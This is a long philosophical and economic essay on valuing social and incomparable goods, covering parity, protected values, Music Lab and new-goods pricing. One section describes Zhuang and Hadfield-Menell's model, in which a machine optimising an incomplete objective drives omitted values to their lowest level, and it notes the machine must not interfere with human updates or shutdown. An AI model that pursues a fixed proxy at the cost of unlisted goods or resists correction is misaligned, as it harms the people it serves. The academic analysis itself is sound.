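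Goods that exist only in a group can be harder to add up, but they can still be added. Suppose a duet is worth 5 to Ann if Bob cares about it and nothing to her if he doesn't, and its worth to Bob depends on Ann in the same way. The total is 10 when both care and falls to 0 if either loses interest. Crediting each player with the difference they make to the total would therefore count 10 twice and value the duet at 20. Asking Ann what she would get from playing with somebody indifferent would also give the wrong value, since she would get nothing. Asking each player what the actual duet is worth to them gives the correct total, 5 + 5 = 10.

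Vuille argues that friendship is good for the pair only because it is good for each friend, and that none of Taylor's examples meets the strict definition of an irreducibly social good, which must be more than a set of individual goods. He then proposes a weaker definition, on which a good is irreducibly social if it can be good for one person only when it is also good for others. Parties, love and sporting contests meet this definition. A utilitarian can accept all of these, since Harsanyi's theorem does not require one person's utility to be independent of another's.

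Taylor's argument refutes welfarism only if a culture has value beyond its benefits to its members. We can test this by imagining two towns whose residents are equally satisfied, now and in the future, but one has the broken-phrase music and the other has a very good radio station. A welfarist who counts only satisfaction has to call the towns equally good, and many people would disagree. But a welfarist who counts preferences can reply that the players want this music, not just a pleasant evening, so a radio station would not satisfy their preference. Taylor's argument is therefore much stronger against measuring everything by satisfaction than against counting what people care about. It still gives a council good reason not to treat the music as replaceable by anything equally satisfying.

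### Goods without a common scale

Taylor's argument concerns shared goods, but a person choosing alone can also lack a scale for her options. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, writes that philosophers have used "incommensurable" for a jumble of loosely related ideas. The most useful distinction is between incommensurable options and incomparable ones. An evening of television and falling in love are incommensurable in the sense that we have no unit for measuring both, but we can still compare them, and most of us would have no trouble choosing.

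The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes two intermediate cases from the philosopher James Griffin. One value trumps another if even the smallest amount of the first is worth more than any amount of the second. In the weaker case, discontinuity, a large enough amount of the first is worth more than any amount of the second. For example, someone might think that a lifetime of friendship is worth more than any number of hot baths, but still happily miss one evening with a friend to take a bath.

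Suppose honesty trumps comfort for someone, so she ranks options by how much honesty they involve and uses comfort only to break ties. She can rank every pair of options, but if both quantities vary continuously, no utility function can represent her ranking. Each level of honesty would need its own interval on the number line to hold all the levels of comfort, and the line cannot fit that many separate intervals. Gérard Debreu published this result in 1954. It limits exact representation more than it limits practice, since an engineer could measure honesty in steps and give each step an enormous weight.

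### The small-improvement argument

Real incomparability would be a more serious problem, and the usual argument for it starts from an ordinary choice. Suppose one of the players has two job offers, one to teach music at the town school and one to design bridges in the city. Teaching would leave her more time to play, while designing bridges would pay better and challenge her in other ways. After much thought, she judges that neither job is better than the other.

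To test whether the two jobs are equally good, suppose the school offers her another £100 a year. The raise plainly makes the teaching job better than it was. If the two original jobs were exactly equal, teaching with the raise would have to be better than designing bridges, just as adding a gram to one side of a balanced scale tips it. But she doesn't find it better. So if her judgements are right, neither of the original jobs was better than the other, and they weren't equally good either.

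One reply is that a person who can't rank two goods just doesn't know how they compare. Someone judging by eye may be unable to say whether a coiled rope is longer than a stick, and cutting a centimetre off the stick won't help, but the rope still has a definite length. Chang answers by looking for a case where ignorance isn't possible, and Goodman (2021) defends this answer in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*. Suppose a diner has tasted the apple pie and the lemon sorbet. The only question is which is tastier to her, and she is the authority on that. She may still find neither tastier, and although she prefers pie with cream to plain pie, she may not find pie with cream tastier than the sorbet.

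This makes ignorance less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a person can judge her own pleasure better than anyone else and still judge it imprecisely. Even so, it would be odd to insist that one career must be better by some undetectable amount when we can't say what further fact would make it better.

Joseph Raz accepts the conclusion and holds that in such cases no comparison applies. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang argues instead that there is a fourth way for two things to compare, besides "better", "worse" and "equally good". They can be on a par. Unlike equality, parity isn't transitive. Pie with cream is on a par with sorbet, and sorbet is on a par with plain pie, but pie with cream is better than plain pie.

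To show that such options are comparable, Chang starts with a great composer and a hopeless painter. We can easily compare these two, since the composer is more creative. Chang then imagines a slightly better painter, then another, and so on up to Michelangelo. If one small improvement can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, the composer and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that this exploits the vagueness of "comparable". The same reasoning leads to the false conclusion that removing grains one at a time never turns a heap of sand into something else.

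John Broome thinks vagueness fully explains why we sometimes can't say which of two options is better. He imagines comparing a career in teaching with one designing bridges, while gradually raising the teaching salary. At a very low salary teaching is worse, and at a very high one it is better. In between is a range of salaries where we can't say that it is either. This range doesn't seem to begin or end at an exact pound.

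Broome then relies on the collapsing principle. If it is false that bridges are better than teaching, and it isn't false that teaching is better than bridges, then teaching is better. He supports this with the example of a judge who must award a prize to one of two candidates. If it is false that the second is better and not false that the first is, giving the prize to the second would be wrong. At a salary near the top of the range, someone who believes in definite incomparability says it is false that bridges are better. If it is also unclear whether teaching is better, the principle implies that teaching *is* better, so it wasn't unclear after all. Definite incomparability would therefore need sharp boundaries. Since the boundaries are blurred, Broome concludes that it is vague throughout the range which job is better.

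Critics have offered counterexamples to the principle. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* also disputes the argument and describes a formal model in which some comparisons are vague and others involve real incommensurability. The model draws on the idea that one thing is better than another when it is fitting to prefer it. If it would be reasonable to prefer either of two jobs, neither is better, and they need not be equal.

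### Commitment

These readings lead to different advice. If the player is ignorant, she should keep investigating. If the comparison is vague, more facts won't help, and she has to draw a line somewhere. Given reasons, such as the pay and the hours, don't depend on the player's will. When they are on a par, Chang thinks the player can do more than pick. She can put her will behind some feature of one job, such as being a person who passes music on to children, and this commitment gives her a new reason to choose it. She could also drift into the job, choosing it without such a commitment.

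Chang holds that commitment can create reasons only where the given reasons don't settle the choice, which answers the worry that people could justify even a plainly worse option by committing to it. It is still unclear whether the commitment adds a reason or only expresses a decision. If the player changes her mind the next day and commits to the bridges with equal sincerity, she seems to have done nothing wrong, at least if no one has relied on her yet. But most of us think that after ten years of teaching she has reasons to stay that she didn't have at the start, and Chang's account explains this better than one on which she merely picked at random.

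### Anderson on ways of valuing

Elizabeth Anderson not only denies that goods always share a scale but also argues, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), that the ways people value things differ in kind, not only in strength. We properly value a hammer by using it, a stranger by respecting her, and a friend or child by loving them. Each way of valuing involves its own emotions and its own rules about how to treat what is valued. Respect for a stranger, for example, rules out deceiving her even when it would be useful.

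Suppose one of the players owns her late teacher's fiddle and refuses a neighbour's offer of £500 for it. An economist might infer that the fiddle is worth more than £500 to her, and raise the offer to find out how much more. On Anderson's view, this inference misdescribes her attitude, because it treats the fiddle as something she values highly for its use, when she values it as a reminder of someone she loved. Valuing it that way gives her reasons, which a price leaves out, to look after it and to lend it only to careful players.

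The economist can point out that the fiddle's owner might sell it to pay for her son's operation. If so, she has ranked the two, and anyone predicting her choices can record the ranking. Anderson can accept this. The owner can choose between a duty to her son and loyalty to her teacher without measuring both in the same unit, and she may feel that she has wronged nobody but still lost something that money won't replace. Anderson's argument is therefore stronger as a claim about how to describe value than as a claim about how to make decisions. A system that stored only the ranking could correctly predict the sale and then make the serious mistake of offering the owner an identical fiddle as full compensation.

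It also makes budgeting hard for councils. They have to divide money between fiddles and operations, and respecting each good in the appropriate way doesn't determine how much to spend on each. Anderson thinks people should settle such questions by giving each other reasons in public, not by totalling what they would pay. That can work for a council meeting, but it is slow, and the people who argue best may get more than their share.

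### Hard choices and a single objective function

Goodman applies Chang's view to AI. Engineers train a program by giving it an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about a result to one number. Any two numbers are equal or one is larger, so Goodman argues that no such numbers can represent two options that are on a par, and that AI can't resolve the choice between them. He takes this to refute the reward hypothesis, the computer scientist Richard Sutton's proposal that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward.

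He also objects to Russell's plan for learning what people value from their behaviour. If Alice chooses pie over sorbet, a program that assumes a utility function infers that she finds the pie at least as good as the sorbet. If it then learns that she prefers pie with cream to plain pie, it predicts that she'll tend to choose pie with cream over sorbet. Both inferences are mistaken if pie and sorbet are on a par. And if she creates some of her reasons by committing, the program couldn't have discovered those reasons before she chose.

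Goodman's main case is fairness in hiring. Suppose 60% of the women who apply for a job would do it well, and 40% of the men. A program that knows nothing else about them could give every woman a score of 0.6 and every man 0.4. These scores are calibrated, because they match each group's success rate. But a woman who would do the job well gets a higher score than a man who would do it equally well. Giving everyone 0.5 removes that difference, but the scores are then no longer calibrated. Goodman cites a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that such conditions generally can't be met together. He concludes that the competing definitions of fairness are on a par, so people have to commit to one, and that delegating this choice to AI would be "unconscionable".

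The proof doesn't establish parity, though, because two conditions can be incompatible even when one clearly matters more, as may be the case for some jobs. Goodman supplies the missing step by calling fairness an essentially contested concept, meaning that respectable arguments never settle disputes about it. That is plausible for some pairs of definitions, but each pair would need its own argument.

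Goodman's general argument also infers too much about what a program can represent from how engineers train it. Suppose engineers ask people to compare pairs of jobs and answer "better", "worse", "equal" or "on a par". They could train a program to predict these answers by penalising its errors with a single number. That number measures the program's errors, not the worth of the jobs, so the trained program could correctly classify teaching and designing bridges as on a par. A program trained on a single objective can therefore still identify hard choices. Goodman's point applies to systems that give each option a single score and act on the highest, as chatbots do when reward models shape their answers.

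Chang draws a similar lesson in her own writing on AI. She proposes that designers build machines that recognise hard choices and leave the commitment to people. Her conclusion is less sweeping and more useful than Goodman's.

### Replacing the single number

Mathematicians have long known how to represent preferences with gaps. A partial order is a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. Robert Aumann studied utility theory without the assumption that people can rank everything in 1962, and in 2004 Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved that a partial order over gambles which meets the other standard conditions corresponds to a whole set of utility functions:

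$$A \succeq B \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \mathbb{E}[u(A)] \ge \mathbb{E}[u(B)] \ \text{ for every } u \text{ in the set } \mathcal{U}.$$

One option is better than another only if every function in the set ranks it at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. If one function ranks the first option higher and another ranks the second higher, the overall ranking does not place either option above the other.

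The player's choice fits this well. Suppose we score each job for music and for pay, and any weight on music from 0.4 to 0.6 is reasonable, with the remaining weight on pay.

| Job | Music | Pay | Total if music has weight 0.4 | Total if music has weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 8 | 3 | 5.00 | 6.00 |
| Teaching with a small raise | 8 | 3.1 | 5.06 | 6.04 |
| Teaching with a large raise | 8 | 5 | 6.20 | 6.80 |
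| Designing bridges | 3 | 8 | 6.00 | 5.00 |

Teaching ranks higher at one end of the range of weightings and bridges rank higher at the other, so neither is better. The small raise improves teaching on every weighting but still leaves bridges ahead on some, while the large raise puts teaching ahead on all of them. This reproduces the small-improvement argument with ordinary arithmetic, and it works under either interpretation of the disagreement between weightings. Broome can treat each weighting as one way of making a vague comparison precise, while Raz and Chang can treat the disagreement as a real feature of the options.

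Engineers can do something similar in reinforcement learning by replacing the single reward with a vector, which is a list of rewards, one for each thing that matters. A program can then learn several ways of behaving, none of which beats another on every reward. Sutton and three colleagues argued in 2021 that maximising a single reward is enough to produce intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues replied that it isn't, and recommended vectors partly because people could change the balance between rewards later without training the system again.

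So Goodman is wrong if he means that no mathematical objective can represent a hard choice. But the difficulty returns when the system has to act. Suppose an assistant must accept one job for the player by noon and can't reach her. It could average the reasonable weights, which gives music and pay 0.5 each. Teaching and bridges then tie at 5.5, so the small raise decides the choice, which the player said it shouldn't. The assistant could choose at random, which is defensible once but gives her no reason to be glad of the result. Or it could follow a default. But if an assistant used by a million people always favours pay in such cases, it has a policy about how much music matters, even though no single decision was wrong.

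Asking the person avoids these problems when there is time, and it lets her commit. It doesn't help when the people affected disagree, or when the system must make thousands of such decisions an hour.

Someone also has to choose the range of weights. If every weight from 0 to 1 counts as reasonable, even the large raise doesn't make teaching better, because a person who cares only about pay would still choose bridges. Most interesting choices then stay open, and the system gives little guidance. If only one weight counts as reasonable, all options are again ranked on a single scale. The theorem guarantees that a suitable set of utility functions exists for a given partial order, but it doesn't determine which comparisons to leave open.

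### Incomparability without a group

These arguments don't show that communities must define what is valuable, although critics of preference-based AI sometimes conclude this from the failure of a single scale. Chang's diner compares two desserts by how they taste to her, and she doesn't need a practice or community to tell her that they are on a par. The player choosing between jobs may commit to one without consulting the other forty-nine, and the town can't make the commitment for her.

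The reverse inference also fails, because an irreducibly social good can still be ranked against other goods. Suppose Taylor is right that the music is such a good. The residents could still agree that keeping it matters more than a new car park and less than the clinic, and a utility function could represent that ranking with three numbers. But they couldn't calculate the number for the music by adding up what each resident gets from it. They would have to judge the music as a whole. The fifty players probably know most about it, but that gives them no special knowledge of the clinic.

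## Experiments on how people and groups value things

If the residents have to judge the town's music as a whole, their judgement may depend on what they know of their neighbours' tastes, whether the council offers them money to give the music up, and how the question is worded. Researchers have run experiments on all three influences.

### The same songs in eight separate worlds

A town has only one history, so nobody can check whether its favourite music would become popular again if events were replayed. To get around this, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a music website called Music Lab and ran several copies of the same market in parallel. Over two experiments they recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website popular with American teenagers. Visitors could choose from 48 songs by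 unknown bands. After playing a song, they rated it from one to five stars and could then download it.

In each experiment, about 1,400 randomly chosen visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others joined one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads, and nobody saw the counts from another world.

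The worlds came to prefer different songs. A song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group, so chance differences in taste don't explain the whole gap. Success was also more unequal in the worlds than in the independent group. The Gini coefficient measures this inequality on a scale from 0, where every song does equally well, to 1. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the worlds when songs appeared in random order. In the other experiment, which listed songs by popularity, it ranged from 0.45 to 0.56, compared with about 0.19 for the independent group.

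Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and Watts (2009) later called the same measure "appeal" in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, and said that it isn't necessarily quality. "Appeal" is a better name, because downloads by people who can't see each other's choices are still a count of preferences. Music Lab compares preferences formed alone with preferences formed in company, and has no separate measure of whether a song is good.

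The 2009 paper also reports a repeat of the experiment with 2,930 older and more international visitors, using two worlds and one independent group. Seeing other people's downloads again made success more unequal and less predictable, but different songs became popular. The songs' average ranks had a correlation of 0.93 between the two mainly teenage experiments, but only 0.52 between the teenagers who saw a sorted list and the older visitors. An acoustic ballad called "Life's Mystery" finished in the bottom half in six of the eight teenage worlds, but came fifth and sixth in the two worlds of older visitors. So a song's success depended on the audience's existing tastes as well as on who happened to download it early.

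Ormerod and Glass (2009) reanalysed the original data in *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market* and derived a rule for identifying the eventual winner early on. They describe the rule as imperfect but useful in practice, and they checked it on similar data that they hadn't used to construct it. People could often identify the winner once the downloads had started, though nobody could have named it beforehand, which is what we would expect if early leads tend to last.

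### Did the worlds create value or mislead their members?

The differences between the worlds' song rankings don't show whether a song's value depends on the group, because we would expect them either way. Someone who thinks groups make things valuable could say that each world developed its own taste, and that its top song was the best song there. Someone who disagrees could say that the early downloads were partly luck and that later visitors mistook them for evidence of quality.

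Another possible explanation is that popularity mostly affected what people heard, and had less effect on what they liked. With the sorted list, visitors had almost a 50% chance of playing the most popular song and about a 5% chance of playing one in the middle. They couldn't download a song without playing it, so few people had the chance to download an unpopular one. Once teenagers in that experiment had played a song, they downloaded it 40% of the time in the worlds and 38% of the time in the independent group. These similar rates support the explanation, but the averages could hide changes for particular songs, and the gap was larger among the older visitors, at 19% and 14%.

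In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the popularity ranking of songs in a market with 12,207 participants. Most songs that falsely appeared popular became more popular, but the most appealing songs eventually recovered, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. This is evidence against the crude view that a group will come to like whatever it believes its members like. In *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, Van de Rijt describes how such a recovery can happen. If enough people ignore popularity and choose the better option, their choices give others a reason to choose it too, and it can regain the lead.

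None of this tests Joseph Raz's claim that shared practices sustain some values. The median visitor to Music Lab played one song and downloaded none. Unlike the fifty players in the town, visitors couldn't discuss the songs, so they had no chance to develop a standard together or persuade anyone that a song met it.

A closer test would teach the broken-phrase music to several separate groups and let each rehearse and argue for a year. If the groups ended up with different standards, outsiders who had never seen their choices could learn each group's reasons and judge whether they were convincing. If the outsiders came to agree with a group, imitation alone would not explain it. Even then, someone could say that each group had discovered a different part of what makes music good.

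### Taboo trade-offs

People may treat a choice differently when it involves trading something they consider sacred for money, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock calls a taboo trade-off. In a 2000 study, he and his colleagues described a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a boy's life and keeping a million dollars for the hospital's other needs. Participants thought worse of the administrator if he deliberated for a long time, even if he then saved the boy. But when he had to choose which of two boys to save, they thought better of him for taking his time.

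Asking people to put a price on a sacred value may change their attitude to the person asking if they object even to thinking about the exchange. But some researchers concluded from laboratory work that many sacred values are only "pseudosacred", because people find ways to compromise when the consequences of refusing are bad enough. Atran and Axelrod note in *Reframing Sacred Values* that such research commonly relied on American college student volunteers. Students usually have little at stake in an invented dilemma.

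### Peace deals with money and with symbolic concessions

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, instead surveyed people whose homes and political hopes were at stake. They questioned 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed compromise on the issues in the survey. The researchers classed 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and roughly 80% of the refugees as moral absolutists because they rejected any trade-off over the issue, however much it would benefit their people.

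Each participant considered a hypothetical peace deal that would create two states. A randomly chosen third saw a basic version, another third saw the same deal with a material benefit, and the rest saw it with a symbolic concession from the other side. These were some of the deals:

| Participants | Basic deal | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up any claim to their right of return |
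| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel declares that it gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

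When the deal came with a material benefit, participants who weren't absolutists opposed it less, as an economist would expect, but absolutists became angrier and supported violent opposition more. Symbolic concessions made absolutists less angry and less supportive of violent opposition. Among absolutist students, a symbolic concession multiplied the odds of intense anger and disgust by 0.518. If 20% would have reacted that strongly to the basic deal, about 11% would do so with the concession.

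Ginges and colleagues checked whether a symbolic concession simply made the deal look more likely to work, and found that it didn't seem to make participants more confident of success. This makes their interpretation more plausible, although giving up a legal or historical claim could still have practical advantages that the question about success didn't cover.

The material offers backfired consistently across the populations, which is stronger evidence than a single surprising result. But the deals were hypothetical, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the predicted direction. The evidence that symbolic concessions reduced the settlers' average support for violence was borderline.

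Scott Atran writes in the Library of Social Science (2018) that his work with Ginges and Douglas Medin among Palestinians, Israelis, Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians has found that material incentives can backfire. These groups are varied, but the same researchers were involved each time, so the results aren't independent replications.

### How firm are protected values?

Psychologists use the term "protected value" for something a person says she wouldn't trade for any benefit. Such values can make aggregation impossible. Suppose the council wants to know the average amount residents would pay to keep the music. If 999 say £10 and one says that no sum would be too much, the average has no upper limit, and she alone decides the result. If another resident says the same about the clinic, the council can't compare the two averages.

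Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, suspected that people often make these absolute statements without thinking about exceptions. They read a list of 13 actions to 50 students and asked whether each could ever be acceptable if its benefits were great enough. On average, students said "never" to 57% of the actions. The share of students who said "never" was 28% for eating tuna when tuna boats kill many dolphins, 58% for cutting down an old-growth forest, and 90% for a company dumping its rubbish in a river.

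The interviewer then asked the students to think of benefits that would justify each forbidden action. They could do so for about half of the actions. But only 23% of these counterexamples, covering 10% of all the protected values, led them to change their answer that the action was never acceptable. When students kept their answer, perhaps they thought the exception was too far-fetched to matter.

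A web questionnaire let another 50 people say exactly when an action on a similar list would be acceptable. In 38% of cases, they couldn't imagine any situation in which it would be. In 30% they would accept the action if it saved a human life, but in only 11% if it brought economic benefits. This suggests that some people who say "no benefit" could justify something are thinking mainly about money.

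In later experiments, people were less likely to treat a value as absolute when the harm was small or improbable. When two protected values conflicted, they resolved the conflict much as they would one between ordinary values, though they tended to think that such conflicts don't happen in reality. Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are changeable and open to challenge, and that they need not always prevent cost-effectiveness analysis or negotiation. These experiments support that conclusion better than the interviews do, since people in the interviews kept 90% of their protected values when directly challenged.

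These findings conflict less with those from the peace deals than they first appear to. The absolutists in the West Bank and Gaza had answered a question much like the one the students answered, so some of them might also have accepted an exception after enough thought. Their answers still predicted whether an added benefit would make them more or less hostile. Ginges and colleagues don't claim that sacred values are infinitely valuable. They expected people to accept losses on a sacred value more readily if the other side also gave up something sacred. A mediator who believes that almost everyone's refusal to trade has a limit can therefore still have good reason not to begin by offering money.

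Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, propose that these values are absolute rules about actions, not judgements about consequences. People who want to protect forests often think it would be wrong to buy shares in a logging company, even if their purchase would not affect any forest. They also tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. If so, an engineer who records only how much forest is left is recording the wrong thing. A resident with a rule against selling the players' instruments may refuse to sell one, even if the money would save three others.

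### When a price changes behaviour

Money can also change how people think about things nobody regards as sacred. In a 2000 study, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini observed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a small fine for lateness. Late collections roughly doubled there and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

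The usual explanation is that parents had felt obliged not to keep the teachers waiting unpaid, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Another is that parents may have worried before the fine that a centre would do something drastic, such as refusing to take their child, and then inferred from the small fine that it wouldn't. Both explanations fit the fact that parents didn't return to their old habits when the fine ended. Ten centres in one city are too few to show how often fines have this effect.

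Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee reported a similar reversal in 1997. They surveyed residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that was a possible site for storing nuclear waste, and 50.8% said they would accept the site. Support fell to 24.6% when the researchers asked again and added that the Swiss parliament would compensate every resident. Residents may have thought of accepting the site as a civic duty and not wanted to look as if they were selling their consent. But this was a survey, and an actual payment might have affected them differently.

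Even without a price, the way researchers ask about value can change the answer. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, reviews evidence that people's valuations often ignore how much of a good is at stake. Their answers also vary with facts he considers irrelevant, such as what the good costs to provide and whether humans or nature caused its decline. A council might get the same figure whether it asks what one evening of music is worth or what a whole season is worth, so it couldn't value the season by multiplying the figure for one evening by the number of evenings.

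### Preferences about meanings and procedures

A defender of preferences can accept all of these findings. She would describe the settlers' options as giving up land, giving it up for payment, and giving it up in return for a comparable sacrifice, rather than as land and money. A settler could value these three options at −10, −14 and −6, a consistent ranking that a utility function can represent. Similarly, a Swiss villager may prefer helping her country to being paid for a favour, and a parent may prefer paying a fine to imposing on a teacher.

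This is a good reply to the claim that the experiments refute the preference-satisfaction account. The experiments do, however, rule out the common shortcut of valuing the land and the money separately and adding the two numbers. If the money has any positive value by itself, that method predicts that the paid deal will be more acceptable, but the absolutists found it less acceptable.

The reply is also too easy if the defender decides what an offer meant only after seeing how people responded, because she could then explain any response. To predict the settlers' anger, she has to know beforehand that they would see payment as an insult and a concession as a form of respect. That depends on what land, money and apologies mean in their society. She could learn this from interviews, but not from a record of choices that described each option only by its price. Learning it would not commit her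 to the view that the society's practices make anything valuable.

She also has to decide which of these preferences should count. Baron, in *Value Analysis of Political Behavior*, argues that protected values are often "moralistic" goals, which people try to impose on others regardless of those others' true interests. He thinks reflection can reduce protected values because false beliefs often accompany them. But reflection wouldn't remove a wish that involves no false belief, such as the wish of residents who want the players silenced because they dislike them.

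The experiments can't show which valuation is correct. Half the villagers accepted the waste site as a duty and only a quarter accepted it when offered compensation, but neither result establishes whether the village ought to take the waste. Calling one answer biased assumes a view of what people should care about. Baron, for example, treats it as irrelevant whether humans or nature caused a forest's decline. But a woman whose grandfather planted the forest may care a great deal whether it was lost to a storm or to a logging company, and she isn't obviously mistaken.

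## Models and simulations of goods that an objective did not foresee

The people in these experiments disagreed about how much a forest or a strip of land was worth, but they all knew what they were being asked to value. A system's objective can also leave something out, because its designers overlooked it or it didn't exist when they wrote the objective. Computer scientists have modelled the losses such omissions cause, and economists have a method for valuing goods that are new to a market.

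### What it costs to leave something out

Suppose the town has 100 hours of hall time to divide between $x$ hours of films and $y$ hours of football, and the true value of a division is $\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y}$, so each extra hour of either activity adds less than the one before. An even split is worth $\sqrt{50}+\sqrt{50}$, or about 14.1. If the council's metric counts only films, the council gives all 100 hours to films, and that division is worth $\sqrt{100} = 10$.

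When the fifty players turn up with their music, the true value becomes $\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y}+\sqrt{z}$, where $z$ is the number of hours of music. Splitting the time equally three ways is now worth about 17.3. However well it optimises, a council that scores only films and football will keep choosing 50 hours of each, worth 14.1, because every hour it gives to music lowers its score.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study such omissions in general. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world but give a machine an objective that counts only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The machine maximizes its objective.

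If the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the machine could reduce it, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the metric includes, and get a higher score. This is why football gets no hours when the metric counts only films.

How bad this is depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. In the hall, the worst outcome is no football at all, and the town still gets 10. But residents' trust in each other, for example, could fall past indifference into open hatred. The main theorem shows when the damage has no limit. It requires a compactness condition: for every level of true utility, the set of possible states at least that good is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. If this condition holds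 and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually takes true utility below any given level. If the compactness condition doesn't hold, a machine can pursue at least one incomplete objective indefinitely while true utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem with a feed that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and because users have limited attention, their squares can't add up to more than 100. The best possible result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A feed that counts only revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. In their calculations, optimisation raised true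 utility for a while and then lowered it below its starting level, whichever two attributes the feed counted. Early improvement is therefore weak evidence that an objective is safe to keep pursuing.

### Fixing the objective along the way

One remedy is to forbid the machine from changing anything its objective leaves out. Any increase in its score is then a real improvement, since nothing else has changed. But it is hard to make a machine avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed. The rule also keeps out new goods that the objective omits, so if the hall hosts no music at the start, it never will.

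The other remedy is for people to keep updating the objective. This doesn't help if the machine might destroy an omitted attribute for a negligible gain, and in that worst case people should switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine is efficient, so it reduces omitted attributes only to increase those in the objective. People can then guarantee some improvement by always including the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require. They have to update the objective before the machine has changed the world too much, and the machine must not interfere. Assistance games similarly rely on people continuing to inform the machine.

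Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible result in the model. Suppose the council starts with 50 hours each of films and football, then adds music to the objective. It first lets the machine trade films against music while keeping football fixed. The best division is 25 hours each, which raises the total from 14.1 to 17.1. It then lets the machine trade football against music, which gives them 37.5 hours each and raises the total to 17.2. More rounds bring the total closer to the maximum of 17.3.

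This works only because somebody noticed that music belonged in the objective. In the model, the person's utility function covers every attribute from the start, so she never has to discover that she cares about something. The model is good evidence that fixed objectives are dangerous when they omit things people already value. It doesn't show that those values come from a shared practice, and a preference theorist can accept every theorem in it. It also covers only one person, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave combining different people's preferences to later work.

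*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing an objective with writing a contract, since both require people to turn their goals into something that can guide behaviour. Like objectives, contracts nearly always leave things out. When an unforeseen question comes up, the parties can renegotiate, or a court can decide what they would have intended. This supports updating objectives, but a court can draw on existing customs and purposes, which may be little help with a new kind of good.

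### Putting a price on something new

Economists have a good answer to the objection that preferences can't account for new goods. In 1940 John Hicks suggested treating a good that doesn't exist yet as if it were on sale at its reservation price, a price just high enough that nobody buys it. The good's arrival then counts as a price cut from the reservation price to the actual price, which economists already know how to value.

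Suppose the fifty players start selling recordings. At a price of $p$, people buy $100 - 10p$ of them. The players charge 4, so they sell 60. Demand falls to zero at a price of 10, so 10 is the reservation price. A listener who would have paid 9 gains 5, while one who would have paid only 4 gains nothing. Adding up the gains of all the buyers gives the area of a triangle:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times(10-4)\times 60 = 180$$

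The choices buyers made once the recordings existed are enough to estimate how much better off the recordings made them. The estimate does not require anyone to have had a preference about the recordings beforehand.

Hausman (1996), in *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition*, applied the idea to Apple Cinnamon Cheerios, a cereal that General Mills introduced in 1989. As Nevo explains in *Measurement of Consumer Welfare* (2012), the method is to estimate demand for the product and then calculate its "virtual price", which is Hicks's reservation price. Hausman found that the virtual price was about twice the actual price. If the demand curve were a straight line, shoppers would have gained about half as much as they spent on the cereal.

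He also estimated that the American consumer price index, an official measure of the cost of living, may have overstated cereal prices by about 25% because it ignored new brands. That figure assumes perfect competition. But a company that already sells several cereals might raise their prices when it adds another, so shoppers would gain less. When Hausman allowed for imperfect competition, shoppers' gain was 85% as large, and the overstatement was about 20%.

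The economist Timothy Bresnahan, who co-edited the book in which the study appeared, disputed how Hausman estimated demand. To separate the effect of prices on sales from the effect of demand on prices, Hausman used the prices of the same brands in other cities. He reasoned that cities share the costs of making cereal but not local changes in demand. Bresnahan objected that a national advertising campaign could increase demand everywhere at once. Prices in other cities would then partly reflect the changes in demand that Hausman was trying to exclude.

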